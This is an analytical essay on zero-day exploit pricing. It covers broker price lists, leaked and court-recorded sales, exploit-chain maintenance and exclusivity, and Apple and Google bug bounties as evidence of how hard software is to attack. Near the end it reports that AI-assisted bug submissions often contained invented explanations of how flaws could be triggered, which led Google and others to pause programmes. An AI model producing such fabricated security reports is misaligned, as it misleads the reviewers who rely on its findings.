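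He also gave other explanations for the high Android price. One was that important targets were increasingly using Android phones, which would make a good chain more valuable without making it harder to build. Another was that Android has so many versions that a chain for all of them is almost impossible to find, whereas an iPhone chain will usually work on every iPhone running the same iOS version. This probably makes a universal Android chain expensive, but Android had been fragmented for years, so it explains a high price better than a sudden increase.

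The week before the new list came out, Google revealed that a group of attackers had used booby-trapped websites to hack iPhones on a large scale. The security researcher Dean Pierce told The Daily Swig that exposing so many iPhone exploits should have made the price rise sharply. He wondered whether demand had dropped because spyware firms such as NSO Group could no longer sell to Saudi Arabia, though he doubted that one customer could matter so much. A general drop in demand should also have lowered the zero-click iPhone price, which did not change.

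The size of the reversal is another reason for doubt. In 2016, Bekrar said that sophisticated iPhone exploits were about 7.5 times harder than Android ones, and Reisinger reports that Zerodium set its prices accordingly. The prices were $1.5 million and $200,000, a ratio of 7.5. By September 2019, the ratio for zero-click chains was 0.8. If these ratios measured relative difficulty, Android chains went from less than a seventh as hard as iPhone chains to a quarter harder in three years. Google and Samsung did improve Android's security in that time, but so large a change is hard to believe. More likely, the 2019 Android price was for a more demanding product, or the 2016 price reflected weak demand for Android exploits.

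Crowdfense's prices didn't match the new ranking either. Its maximum was $3 million for both phones in 2019, and its 2024 list put the iPhone ahead again, by $7 million to $5 million. An analyst judging which phone was harder to attack would therefore have reached different conclusions from Zerodium's prices and Crowdfense's.

### A hundredfold increase in one announcement

The most extreme case of a price changing without a matching change in the software's security came in September 2023, when Operation Zero raised its offer for iPhone and Android exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek. Neither phone had become a hundred times harder to attack, and the broker attributed the increase to high demand.

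9to5Mac cites a TechCrunch report that the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions may also have inflated Russian prices, because many researchers would refuse to deal with a Russian company or could not legally do so. Operation Zero would then have to pay extra for everything, but its other offers don't show a consistent premium. It offered $200,000 for exploits of FortiGate and SonicWall firewalls, twice what Crowdfense lists for those brands. For Microsoft Word it offered $150,000, while Crowdfense lists $500,000 for Word or Excel. The lists are from different years and their terms may differ, but the pattern suggests that Operation Zero's clients particularly wanted phone and firewall exploits.

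Zerodium offered $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain and $2.5 million for an Android one in both September 2019 and September 2023. Over an overlapping five-year period, Crowdfense raised its iPhone offer from $3 million to $7 million. If offers tracked hardening, Zerodium's list would imply that iPhones had become no harder to attack, while Crowdfense's would imply that they had become more than twice as hard.

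ForkLog's *The zero-day market* (2026) attributes Zerodium's decline to competition from Crowdfense and other new buyers with more money, and to faster software updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the life of exploits and increased brokers' risk. In January 2025, Zerodium replaced its website with a single page containing its encryption key, ending the longest-running public price list.

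Faster patching is a form of hardening, so this account partly supports the usual explanation for rising prices. Pesoli and colleagues also cite people in the industry who told TechCrunch that exploits now take longer to build and are more complex. These people know the work well, but those who sell exploits benefit when buyers believe this claim.

Crowdfense's budgets suggest that demand grew as well. It set aside $10 million for exploits in 2018, $15 million in 2019 and $30 million in 2024. At its top phone price, the 2019 budget would have paid for five chains:

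$15 million ÷ $3 million = 5

The 2024 budget would have paid for about four at the top iPhone price:

$30 million ÷ $7 million ≈ 4.3

Without the larger budget, two chains at the 2024 price would have used nearly all the money. Harder targets can force a broker to pay more, but its customers must be willing to cover the cost. Zerodium's customers paid through subscriptions, which cost at least $500,000 a year in 2015, according to Bekrar, whom Qamar quotes. At that rate, four subscribers would fund one $2 million chain a year. A broker with more subscribers could raise its offers even if its suppliers' costs stayed the same.

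### Different targets on the same list

Comparing targets on one broker's list removes some of these problems, because the buyer and the date are the same. On the Crowdfense list that TrendAI reproduces, a zero-click iPhone chain is worth up to $7 million, 70 times the $100,000 listed for an exploit that runs code on a Cisco or Fortinet firewall.

TrendAI considers firewall exploits underpriced for what they can do. It points out that attackers have used a single exploit for such a device against hundreds of victims, and that a compromised device can give immediate access to an organisation's network. The price is probably low because these exploits are much easier to make, which would keep them plentiful, rather than because they are less useful. This low price is better evidence that hardening affects prices than the rise in the top iPhone offer, though Crowdfense's customers may simply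 care more about phones.

Tsyrklevich sees some promise in using exploit prices to compare how hard different programs are to attack, but warns that brokers sell both good and bad exploits and that developers have an incentive to quote high prices. Popularity also complicates the comparison, since Zerodium said its payments depended on how widely used the software was as well as how secure it was. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Chrome may well be harder to break into, but it also has far more users, so the fivefold gap can't be read as a measure of difficulty.

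A change in such a gap would be more informative. If one broker kept raising its Chrome price relative to its Firefox price while the two browsers' shares of users stayed the same, a plausible cause would be that Chrome had become harder to exploit relative to Firefox. That comparison would require a detailed price list that one broker updated for years. Zerodium's list is gone, and Crowdfense's top prices for phones and mobile browsers have not changed since 2024.

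## Recorded sales and the accounts of buyers and sellers

Sale prices are much scarcer than offers. The few on record became public because a seller wrote a paper, someone leaked a buyer's email, a newspaper found out, or prosecutors charged a thief. People in the trade have also described what they charge for and why. Their accounts partly support the hardening explanation, but bargaining and demand explain much of what buyers paid.

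### The same exploit at $10,000 and $80,000

In 2007, Charlie Miller published an account of selling an exploit for a flaw in a common Linux program. He had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years when he found the flaw in 2005, which attackers could exploit remotely. After a long dispute with the agency over whether the flaw was classified, he was free to sell the exploit in July 2006. A friend's company offered it to government buyers for a 10 percent commission.

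One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he thought he had probably asked for too little. The deal required the exploit to work against a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. The buyer tested it for more than two weeks without reaching a decision. Miller grew nervous because he had already handed over the code, and he settled for $50,000 without the condition. After his friend's cut, he would have kept $45,000.

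Both negotiations involved the same software, so the difficulty of exploiting it cannot explain why the two buyers' prices differed eightfold. The price is also weak evidence of production cost. Miller found the flaw in an evening, but he does not say how long he spent turning it into an exploit.

His second attempt failed. In January 2007 he tried to help an acquaintance sell an exploit for Microsoft PowerPoint, which he guessed might sell for $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. The offers started at $5,000, and he had settled on $12,000 with a security firm when he learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after its discovery. A list of completed sales leaves out failed attempts like this one. Across both exploits, the average payment was $25,000 before the friend's cut, half the price of the one that sold.

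### What Hacking Team paid

Hacking Team's leaked emails contain the largest set of recorded purchases, and Tsyrklevich used them to reconstruct the following deals. The Flash exploits came from Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer, and the Reader exploit came from Netragard, an American broker.

| Date | What Hacking Team got | Price | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2013 | Flash exploit for Windows and Mac | $45,000 | Shared; $20,000, then $15,000 and $10,000 |
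| Jan 2014 | Second Flash exploit | $40,000 | Shared; $20,000, then two payments of $10,000 |
| After June 2014 | Adobe Reader exploit, apparently without a sandbox escape | $80,500 | Asking price was $100,000 |
| Aug 2014 to Apr 2015 | Windows exploit for escaping browser sandboxes | About $60,000 a year, plus a $20,000 bonus | Consulting contract with its developer |
| Apr 2015 | Third Flash exploit | $39,000 | Shared; 60 percent at once, then two payments of 20 percent |

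Toropov's prices fell gradually over eighteen months, but how long the exploits lasted varied widely. Adobe took about a year and a half to patch the first. The second was still unknown to Adobe when the emails leaked in 2015. Adobe patched the third within a month, and Toropov replaced it for free. Hacking Team had paid nearly the same for each, so the price did not indicate how long an exploit would last.

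The prices of sandbox escapes in the emails are better evidence of hardening. Toropov charged between $35,000 and $45,000 for a shared Flash exploit, which still left the attacker inside the browser's sandbox. Netragard priced one Windows exploit that escaped the sandbox at roughly $90,000 to $120,000 for a shared sale. Escaping the sandbox that browser makers had added therefore seems to have cost attackers at least twice as much as getting into the browser. However, Netragard also advertised a Flash exploit with a sandbox escape for $105,000, which is less than the two would have cost separately.

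Supporting a newer operating system would also have raised the price of the Reader exploit, by 37 percent for the same basic attack. Hacking Team discovered during testing that the exploit did not work on 64-bit Windows 8.1, and the developer offered to add support for another $30,000. Hacking Team apparently declined, so the $30,000 is only an asking price.

The Windows exploit in the table is the closest thing in these records to a production cost. Hacking Team believed that its suppliers were buying exploits and passing on the expense, so it went to a conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. There it found Eugene Ching, who founded a company and delivered the exploit about eight months into his contract. Eight months' pay and the bonus come to

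$60,000 × 8/12 + $20,000 = $60,000

One broker had agreed to sell Hacking Team exclusive rights to a Windows exploit of this type for $95,000, though the sale seems to have fallen through. A Singaporean firm wanted about $360,000 for an exploit that raised an attacker's privileges in Internet Explorer. Making the exploit this way was probably cheaper than buying one, but Ching already had a working demonstration before the contract began and may have bought a missing part from someone else.

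Hacking Team also paid the researcher Rosario Valotta €3,500 a month to search for browser flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs until it crashes. Most of the crashes were useless. Hacking Team worked for months on a promising one in Firefox but lacked the skill to exploit it. The French firm VUPEN later used the same bug to win a hacking contest.

### An urgent customer

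In the best-known sale of an iPhone exploit, the buyer already had the phone. Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that Azimuth Security, an Australian company, created the tool that the FBI used in 2016 to unlock the iPhone of Syed Rizwan Farook, who was responsible for a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The FBI paid $900,000, according to an April 2021 Washington Post report cited in the unsigned compilation *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026).

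At the time, Zerodium's standing offer for an iPhone exploit was $500,000. The FBI paid almost twice as much for a tool that got past the passcode of a phone it physically had. The FBI was investigating a terrorism case and had few other options, which probably raised the price. The two prices also come from different stages of the trade, since Zerodium was buying exploits to resell, whereas Azimuth was selling to the final customer.

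The same compilation lists a 2012 sale in which a broker known as the grugq sold an iPhone exploit to a US government contractor for $250,000 and kept 15 percent. It cites Forbes, whose price list that year gave the same figure as the maximum for an iPhone exploit. If the sale took place as described, the 28-fold rise from the Forbes list to Crowdfense's 2024 offer starts near a real sale price and ends at an advertised maximum, so part of the rise may come from comparing two kinds of price.

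### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The fullest record of what a broker pays comes from the case of Peter Williams, who stole at least eight exploit components from his employer, an American defence contractor, between April 2022 and August 2025. He sold them to the broker Operation Zero under contracts that the US Department of Justice says were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and the department says he received $1.3 million. He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025, and on 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The Treasury Department sanctioned Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, the same day.

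The payments come to an average of

$1.3 million ÷ 8 = $162,500

per component. Operation Zero was publicly offering up to $20 million for a phone exploit chain, about 123 times as much. It would be easy to conclude that the offer was a fiction, but the two figures describe different things.

The $162,500 average includes only money received. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, or $500,000 per component, and would have paid the rest over time for updates and support. At the full $500,000 per component, the offer was 40 times the average price.

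The goods also differed. The $20 million was for a full chain, while the Justice Department calls Williams's tools components, which might be single links of a chain. Prosecutors have never said what software the tools attacked. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) calls them eight "zero-day exploits", which could also describe single links. If a chain needed five parts at $500,000 each, the total would be $2.5 million, an eighth of the advertised maximum. Williams may also have sold weaker tools than he could have. His lawyer told the court that he chose the ones he thought least likely to do harm.

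Individual deals also varied widely around the average. Zero Day, the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, gives the terms of three contracts from court records. The first component sold for $240,000 in 2022, with more due once the buyer confirmed that it worked. The second sold for $2 million in December 2023. The eighth sold for $500,000 in June 2025, with $300,000 due immediately and two later payments of $100,000 each. Those three account for $2.74 million of the $4 million, which leaves an average of about $250,000 for the other five.

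The $2 million contract came just over two months after Operation Zero announced its higher offers. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) quotes a court document in which the government calls the amount "consistent with a public bug bounty" that the broker had advertised. So the published offers bore some relation to real contracts, but the advertised range, from $200,000 to $20 million, was wide enough that most contracts would have fallen inside it. Williams can't have received the full $2 million, because all eight deals together paid him only $1.3 million.

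Because Williams stole the tools, he had no development costs to recover, and any payment that seemed worth the risk of prison was a profit. His prices are therefore some evidence of what one buyer would pay, but not of what the tools cost to develop.

He also had fewer potential buyers than an ordinary seller, because he could not realistically offer stolen American tools to the contractor's own customers, the US government and its allies. Prosecutors say he picked Operation Zero because it paid the highest rates on the open market, so he had at least compared offers. He sold under the name John Taylor, and it isn't clear whether the broker knew who he was. If the broker thought he was an honest researcher, it would have had no reason to ask for a discount on stolen goods.

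The tools were worth far more to Williams's employer than he sold them for. He told the FBI that the theft of two of them, including the one he had sold for $240,000, had cost the company about $35 million. Prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution. Zero Day reports that the court ordered $10 million, on top of $1.3 million under the plea agreement. The company could have sold the same tool to several agencies and charged each for support, so its lost revenue could greatly exceed the price of one copy.

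Operation Zero could also resell its copies, and according to the Treasury Department, it sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams noticed a South Korean broker using code he had sold to the Russians, and he continued selling.

### Which deals become public

Apart from Miller's, these deals became public through a leak, a prosecution or a press investigation, so they are not a random sample. The Hacking Team emails record deals at the lower end of the market. Tsyrklevich explains that many exploit firms sold only to governments and refused to deal with Hacking Team, which left it with small suppliers and the second-rate exploits of established sellers. VUPEN told the company that it reserved iPhone exploits for certain customers. A well-run sale of a phone exploit chain to an intelligence agency would leave no public trace, so the record probably understates what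 the best exploits sell for.

The record is also narrower than it looks, because much of the evidence about the top of the market traces back to one business. In 2018 the defence contractor L3Harris bought Azimuth, the firm that unlocked the San Bernardino phone, and merged it with another company to form Trenchant, where Williams later became general manager. Mark Dowd, whose account of pricing is the most detailed from a seller, co-founded Azimuth.

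A lawsuit filed in July 2026 does not appear to have revealed another price. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet Forensics, a Canadian firm that sells hacking tools to police, accuses a former contractor of passing a secret iPhone flaw to a rival, Paradigm Shift, which then published it. Cult of Mac explains that the flaw is in the read-only code that starts the phone, so Apple can't fix it on phones already sold.

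Even without a price, the case shows how an exploit can lose value while the target stays as weak as before. The affected iPhones are as easy to break into as before the publication, and will remain so. But Magnet's customers can now get the method elsewhere, so Magnet presumably can't charge as much for it.

Sellers' incentive to quote high prices also distorts the record. VUPEN told Hacking Team that a good exploit cost about $100,000 and wasn't worth selling for $50,000, which was a bargaining position as much as a fact. Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, said that exclusive use of an iPhone exploit could cost more than $1 million. Zerodium later offered half as much in its first published price list, and probably neither figure was the market price.

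Where the records contain both an asking price and a later figure, the later figure is lower. Netragard's Reader exploit went from $100,000 to $80,500, a fall of about 20 percent. The $95,000 Windows exploit had started at $150,000, so its price fell by 37 percent. Miller came down by a similar share, from $80,000 to $50,000, though partly in return for dropping a condition. Three negotiations are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that quoted prices need a sizeable discount to estimate sale prices.

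### What "up to" leaves out

Dowd has sold exploits to governments for well over a decade and now runs a new company, Vigilant Labs. In Security Cryptography Whatever's *Zero Day Markets with Mark Dowd* (2024), he says Zerodium's offer of up to $2.5 million for an Android chain is for the best possible case, and that almost nothing a broker receives will match it. His account is more convincing than most sellers' statements about price because it makes his own industry's goods sound cheaper.

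A buyer wants to know which makes of Android phone the exploit chain works on, and whether an attacker can identify the phone before trying it, because trying it on the wrong model might freeze the screen and alert the target. How the exploit is delivered matters just as much. An attacker using an exploit for the phone's radio chip needs a fake base station near the target or help from a phone company. An iMessage exploit may require only the target's Apple ID, so most buyers would prefer it. If the iMessage exploit works only when the sender is one of the target's trusted contacts, its price may drop considerably.

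Stagefright shows that a vulnerability can be alarming without yielding a valuable exploit. This set of flaws, disclosed in 2015, affected most Android phones, and people at the time assumed it was very valuable. But researchers struggled to exploit it reliably through picture messages. Dowd recalls one attempt that needed about 2,000 messages and a victim who did nothing to disturb the phone's memory in the meantime. The best public exploits worked through the browser, where attackers already had other ways in.

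Turning a demonstration into a product is often most of the work. An exploit may succeed 70 percent of the time on the two phones on a researcher's desk, while a customer wants more than 95 percent on many models. A higher price for reliability can reflect hardening, because mitigations make memory errors harder to exploit consistently. But it can also reflect a more cautious buyer, since an intelligence agency that fears discovery will pay for the last few percentage points even if the phone's defences haven't changed.

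### Maintenance, instalments and exclusivity

An exploit also needs upkeep, because some software updates force its developers to rewrite large parts of it. Dowd uses this to dispute the idea that agencies hoard dozens of exploits for the same browser. Developers tend to settle on one best technique and build it into all their exploits, so a single new mitigation can disable twenty at once.

The contract determines who pays for repairs. Dowd expects a seller to cope with a change that makes the phone's memory harder to manipulate, but not to defeat a new layer of kernel protection as part of routine maintenance. Some vendors leave maintenance to the buyer, while others sell subscriptions that promise continuing access to a program such as Chrome, regardless of which bug provides it. One of Williams's contracts priced maintenance at $10,000 a month for at least three months.

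Thomas Ptacek, one of the podcast's hosts, recalls a talk at the Black Hat security conference about payment in instalments. He probably means the 2019 talk by the former broker Maor Shwartz, whose slides are linked in the podcast's notes. Dowd replies that whether payment is staged depends on what the parties agree. Staged payment was usual in the recorded deals. Toropov got between 44 and 60 percent at the start, and Williams was due 60 percent of his last contract. Staging the payments divided the risk of a patch in much the same way for an Italian spyware firm in 2013 and a Russian broker in 2025.

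Exclusivity is changing faster. Dowd says that sellers used to supply the same exploit to many agencies, sometimes to several in the same country, because intelligence services don't like to reveal their methods even to allies. Buyers disliked this but tolerated it, since few exploits were caught in use. Security teams such as Google's and Kaspersky's have since become much better at finding them. One careless customer can now ruin an exploit for everyone else who bought it, and Dowd expects intelligence agencies, though perhaps not the police, to demand exclusivity more often.

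This would raise prices even if exploits took no more work to make. Suppose a team needs $3 million from a chain. It can charge three agencies $1 million each, or one agency $3 million for sole use. The ratio is the same as Toropov's, so the example is plausible. Better detection does help defenders, but the threefold increase in price would greatly exaggerate how much.

### Longer chains and the $10 million forecast

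Dowd's strongest evidence for hardening is the growing number of parts an exploit chain needs. Attackers could once take over a phone with two bugs, one to get in remotely and one for the kernel. Browser sandboxes made a third necessary. Apple then added more protections around the kernel, and a developer may now have to keep five parts working instead of three. If one essential part fails, a firm that sells only complete chains has nothing to deliver until it finds a replacement.

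Attackers also get less access for the extra work. A kernel exploit used to let them run any code they liked. Later exploits let them only read and write the kernel's memory, and newer protections block even that access to the most important data. A buyer who pays twice as much for an exploit chain may therefore be getting a less powerful one, in which case the price alone would understate how much the defences had improved.

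From these trends Dowd predicted, in about 2018, that full chains would eventually cost $10 million or more and that far fewer buyers would have them. Published offers have moved in that direction. Crowdfense offered up to $9 million for an attack through text messages, and Operation Zero's highest offer was $20 million. But the largest recorded sale is Williams's $2 million contract, which the broker never paid in full. Dowd also sells exploits for a living, so he has an interest in predicting high prices, even if his reasons for the prediction are good.

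He also describes what might hold prices down. Customers buy a chain to get information, so an agency that can copy one file from a phone may decide it doesn't need control of the whole device. Smaller agencies may have to settle for exploits that work only on older phones, or ask a richer partner for help.

After Dowd left the conversation, Ptacek argued that rich governments can easily afford full chains because hacking a phone replaces surveillance by people, whose salaries and health insurance cost far more than an exploit. His co-host David Adrian added that as weaker firms drop out, the remaining ones can charge more, provided they still find enough exploits to meet demand. Hardening would then raise prices both by making exploits more expensive to develop and by leaving fewer firms to sell them.

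The table sorts the influences in these accounts by what a higher price would be evidence of.

| What raises the price | Evidence of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More parts in a chain | Hardening | Each new barrier needs another exploit |
| More frequent repairs | Hardening | Updates and mitigations break working code |
| Support for a newer system | Hardening | The old method no longer works there |
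| Reliability on many models | Both | Defences make it harder, and cautious buyers want more of it |
| No action by the victim | Both | It is harder to achieve and more useful |
| Sole use | Both | Detection makes sharing risky, and buyers compete for one copy |
| Shorter working life | Both | Defenders find exploits sooner, and buyers need replacements |
| An app popular with a buyer's targets | Demand | The same flaw is worth little to other buyers |
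| An urgent case | Demand | The buyer can't wait for a cheaper method |
| Middlemen's fees | Neither | They go to whoever has the contacts |

The last row matters most in the American market that DeSombre Bernsen studied for the Atlantic Council. An analyst can't subtract middlemen's fees from a sale price without knowing how many middlemen handled the deal. The influences in the first three rows are easier to isolate, because an exploit firm could track them without prices by counting the parts in its chains and the hours its staff spend on repairs each year.

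## Bug bounties and hacking contests as prices set by defenders

Apple and Google publish what they will pay for exploits against their own products, and they sometimes reveal how many people have collected a bounty. Brokers rarely reveal how many people they have paid. A bounty is an offer price that the company sets for its own reasons, but because outsiders can try to claim it, how often they succeed gives some indication of how hard the product is to attack.

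### The top rewards at Apple and Google

Apple's first bounty, in 2016, offered up to $200,000. Its public programme opened in 2020 and came to offer $1 million for a zero-click chain, which Apple raised to $2 million in November 2025. Bonuses can bring a single payment above $5 million. One such bonus is for exploits that also get past Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people at high risk of attack.

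Apple's maximum bounty rose tenfold in nine years, or about 29 percent a year. That is close to the 32 percent a year between Forbes's 2012 iPhone price and Crowdfense's 2024 offer. The two series aren't independent, because a company that wants bug reports has to consider what brokers pay. Apple has also narrowed the gap with brokers. Zerodium's iPhone offer in September 2016 was 7.5 times Apple's maximum, while Crowdfense's is now 3.5 times.

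Apple says it increased its rewards partly because its newer defences make exploits much slower to develop, and it wants to keep researchers working on its phones. It also wants reports that resemble real attacks, so it raised its rewards for remote entry and cut those for methods that attackers seldom use.

Google started its Android bug bounty programme in 2015. According to TechYes (2019), the programme had paid out over $4 million by the time Google added a reward for breaking the Titan M, the security chip in its Pixel phones. The top Titan M reward was $1 million until spring 2026, when Google raised it to $1.5 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*.

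| Company and date | Reward for | Old maximum | New maximum | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Nov 2025 | Zero-click chain | $1 million | $2 million | 2 |
| Apple, Nov 2025 | One-click chain | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 |
| Apple, Nov 2025 | Wireless attack from nearby | $250,000 | $1 million | 4 |
| Apple, Nov 2025 | Attack on a locked device in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 |
| Apple, Nov 2025 | Escape from an app's sandbox | $150,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 |
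| Google, spring 2026 | Zero-click Titan M exploit, persistent | $1 million | $1.5 million | 1.5 |
| Google, spring 2026 | The same without persistence | $500,000 | $750,000 | 1.5 |
| Google, spring 2026 | Data taken from the secure chip | $250,000 | $375,000 | 1.5 |
| Google, spring 2026 | Chrome full chain | $250,000 | $250,000 | 1 |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain how much Apple raised each reward. The one-click reward quadrupled while the zero-click reward only doubled, and it seems unlikely that the difficulty of one-click attacks had grown that much faster. The one-click reward is now half the zero-click reward, the same ratio as on Zerodium's and Crowdfense's lists. The wireless reward also quadrupled, although Apple has never seen a real zero-click attack that relied only on being near the phone. Apple had begun making its own modem and wireless chips, and presumably wanted researchers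 to test them.

Google's three Android increases are all exactly 50 percent. Google is unlikely to have arrived at the same figure three times by judging separately how hard each attack had become, so it was mainly steering researchers towards particular work. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that the programme targets flaws that automated tools struggle to detect.

In the same announcement, Google cut many ordinary Chrome rewards, some of them to a tenth of their previous amount, and set the base reward for a memory-safety flaw at $500. Rewards like these don't measure hardness, because Android did not become 50 percent harder to attack, nor parts of Chrome ten times easier, on the day Google announced the changes.

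The Chrome cut did not last. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reports that in October Google raised the base reward for memory corruption to $2,000, with up to $20,000 for flaws that let an attacker control what the browser writes to memory. A fourfold rise within months can't reflect a change in the browser's security. The base reward is no better a guide over a longer period, since The Verge Today gives the usual base rewards in 2012 as $500 or $1,000, and Chrome has gained many defences since then.

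### What an unclaimed reward can prove

By Schechter's argument, a reward that capable people leave unclaimed sets a lower limit on the cost to break. In practice that limit is below the advertised reward, R, because a researcher with a working exploit can't be sure of getting paid. If q is the chance of receiving the full reward, a team will stay away when

C/p > q × R

where C/p is the production cost, failed attempts included. With a $2 million reward and an invented 60 percent chance of full payment, the lack of claims implies a production cost above $1.2 million.

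Chrome's rules show why q can be well below one. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, as it stood in late 2024, only the first usable report of a flaw could earn a reward. A researcher got nothing if Google's automated testing found the flaw within 48 hours of the report. A panel decided the reward only after Google fixed the flaw.

Two other Chrome rules conflicted with Schechter's conditions. Researchers could hide their names from the public but had to identify themselves to receive payment. Google also refused to reward anyone who had privately disclosed the flaw to a third party for any purpose other than fixing it. Someone who could buy a Chrome exploit for $100,000 therefore couldn't hand it in for $250,000, so Google's reward could go unclaimed even while exploits were cheap on the private market.

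Apple's target flags make rewards less uncertain, because each flag has a set reward and Apple processes the payment once it has verified the flag, without waiting for a fix. The same advertised amount is therefore worth more to a researcher, so Apple's 2025 increase was larger in practice than the increase in advertised amounts.

A team will also leave a reward unclaimed if it has a better offer. A chain that costs $1.25 million to produce would earn a profit at Apple's $2 million reward, but its developers may prefer to sell to a broker who offers up to $7 million. Google acknowledges in the Chrome FAQ that brokers may pay more.

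An unclaimed bounty means little if very few people could claim it. Suppose only three teams can build an iPhone exploit chain, and each has a 30 percent chance of trying to build one for Apple in a given year. The chance that none of them tries is 0.7³, or about 34 percent. With thirty such teams, it would be about 1 in 44,000.

Google's Project Zero Prize shows how hard it is to interpret an unclaimed reward. From September 2016, Google offered $200,000 to the first team that could take over an Android phone knowing only its number and email address. Zerodium offered the same amount for an Android exploit that month. After six months, Google had received no valid entries. Such an attack may have cost more than $200,000 to develop, but Google also suggested that other contests had asked for easier attacks.

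When no one claims a reward, a company can raise it and wait again. Apple has never received a report of a complete bypass of Gatekeeper, the Mac's check on newly installed apps, that works without any action by the user, and no one has shown it a way to get broad unauthorised access to iCloud. It now offers $100,000 for the first and $1 million for the second. The earlier lack of claims doesn't show whether the cost of finding either exploit exceeds these new amounts.

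Google did something similar in August 2012, adding bonuses of $1,000 or more after reports from outsiders fell sharply. It attributed the fall to a more secure browser. The Chromium Blog (2012) post included a bonus for a serious flaw in libjpeg, an image library in which nobody had found one for well over a decade. The fall in reports might also have meant that researchers had found better-paid work, which Google could test cheaply by raising rewards.

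A claimed reward is also a weaker upper limit on cost than Schechter assumed, because a firm that wants publicity could claim a reward that doesn't cover its costs. Google paid $250,000 for a Chrome exploit to XBOW, which sells AI tools for security testing (Cubbins, 2026, *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit*). Crowdfense lists a full chain against desktop Chrome at up to $1.5 million, six times as much. Publicity for XBOW's product was probably worth part of the difference. XBOW may well have made a profit even so, since it needed only six days.

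### Counting successful claims

Apple could raise its maximum reward to $2 million without anyone attacking an iPhone. A successful claim requires someone to break the product, so the number of claims gives evidence about how hard the product is to exploit that the maximum reward doesn't. If successful claims fall from twelve a year to three while a programme's rules and reward stay the same, either the product has become harder to exploit or people have stopped trying. If the company then doubles the reward and claims return to twelve, capable people are evidently still around and want more money for the work, though better offers from brokers could have the same effect.

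Counting bounty claims works best when the target is fixed, as it is in Google's kernelCTF and v8CTF contests, which cover the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Google runs a known version of the software, and entrants prove their exploit works by using it to read a secret string from Google's machine. Google publishes the successful entries, so outsiders can count them and see how long each version ran before someone exploited it.

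Both contests also accept some exploits for flaws that are already public. These entries are a good test of mitigations, because the entrant only needs to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, but they don't measure the cost of finding a flaw. Google could add a mitigation and watch whether such entries become rarer.

Contest rules can hide the effect of a mitigation. If a contest pays only the first team to break each version, ten teams with working exploits produce one successful claim, and a mitigation that stops nine of them leaves the count at one. The time until the first success and the number of teams that tried and failed would be more informative.

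Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack up-to-date phones, browsers and other products in front of judges, publishes failed attempts as well as successes. Its success rate is still a poor measure of how hard the products are to hack, because teams prepare in advance and tend to enter only when they have a working exploit. The results therefore omit teams that gave up before the contest, even after months of work.

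Totals from events with changing targets are even harder to compare. At bugSWAT, Google invites researchers to attack its products together. Google (2025) paid them $370,000 across two such events in 2024. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists four events that together paid about $2.9 million, eight times as much. More than half of that came from one event on cloud services, which paid

$1,600,000 ÷ 130 ≈ $12,300

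per report filed. The other three averaged about $5,300. Google may consider cloud flaws more damaging, or the researchers at that event may have found better ones. Neither would show that its cloud is easier to break into than its other products.

### Reports written with AI

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March 2026, the company had already received more Chrome bug reports that year than in all of 2025. Reports were therefore arriving at least four times as fast as the year before. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) attributes the increase in security bugs to AI models that are better at finding them. Google had also published a file that researchers can give to their AI agents to help them find relevant bugs.

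Google's AI tools were also finding flaws in Chrome. Versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. An outside report of a flaw that Google's tools would soon find anyway is worth little to Google. The company changed the Chrome rewards so that researchers would look for flaws its tools were missing and send reports its automated systems could process.

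The main problem in Google's open-source programme was bad reports. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes some reports with invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and others that identified real mistakes in code an attacker could never reach. In March 2026, Google began to require stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws.

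This wasn't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in the open-source programme, which had paid between $100 and $31,337. Google said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). It still accepts reports about supply-chain attacks and plans to give an update on the rest in early 2027.

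Invalid reports cost money even though they earn no reward. Pesoli and colleagues count validation as part of the cost of producing a finding, and divide the total by the number of reports that turn out to be genuine. Google's staff used to spend from 5 to more than 30 minutes on each Chrome report. Suppose a report takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $150 an hour, or $75. If half the reports are genuine, checking costs $150 for each genuine one. If only 2 percent are, it costs

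$75 ÷ 0.02 = $3,750

which is more than Chrome's new base reward. The company may then pay less per flaw, or close the programme, even though the flaws are as serious and as hard to find as before.

Several smaller programmes also stopped paying or taking reports. SecurityWeek reports that the Internet Bug Bounty, which funds rewards for open-source software, paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research. The Node.js project, which depended on that money, stopped paying rewards but still accepts reports, according to InfoWorld. The programme for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had stopped taking submissions in January. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) describes how GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one in July.

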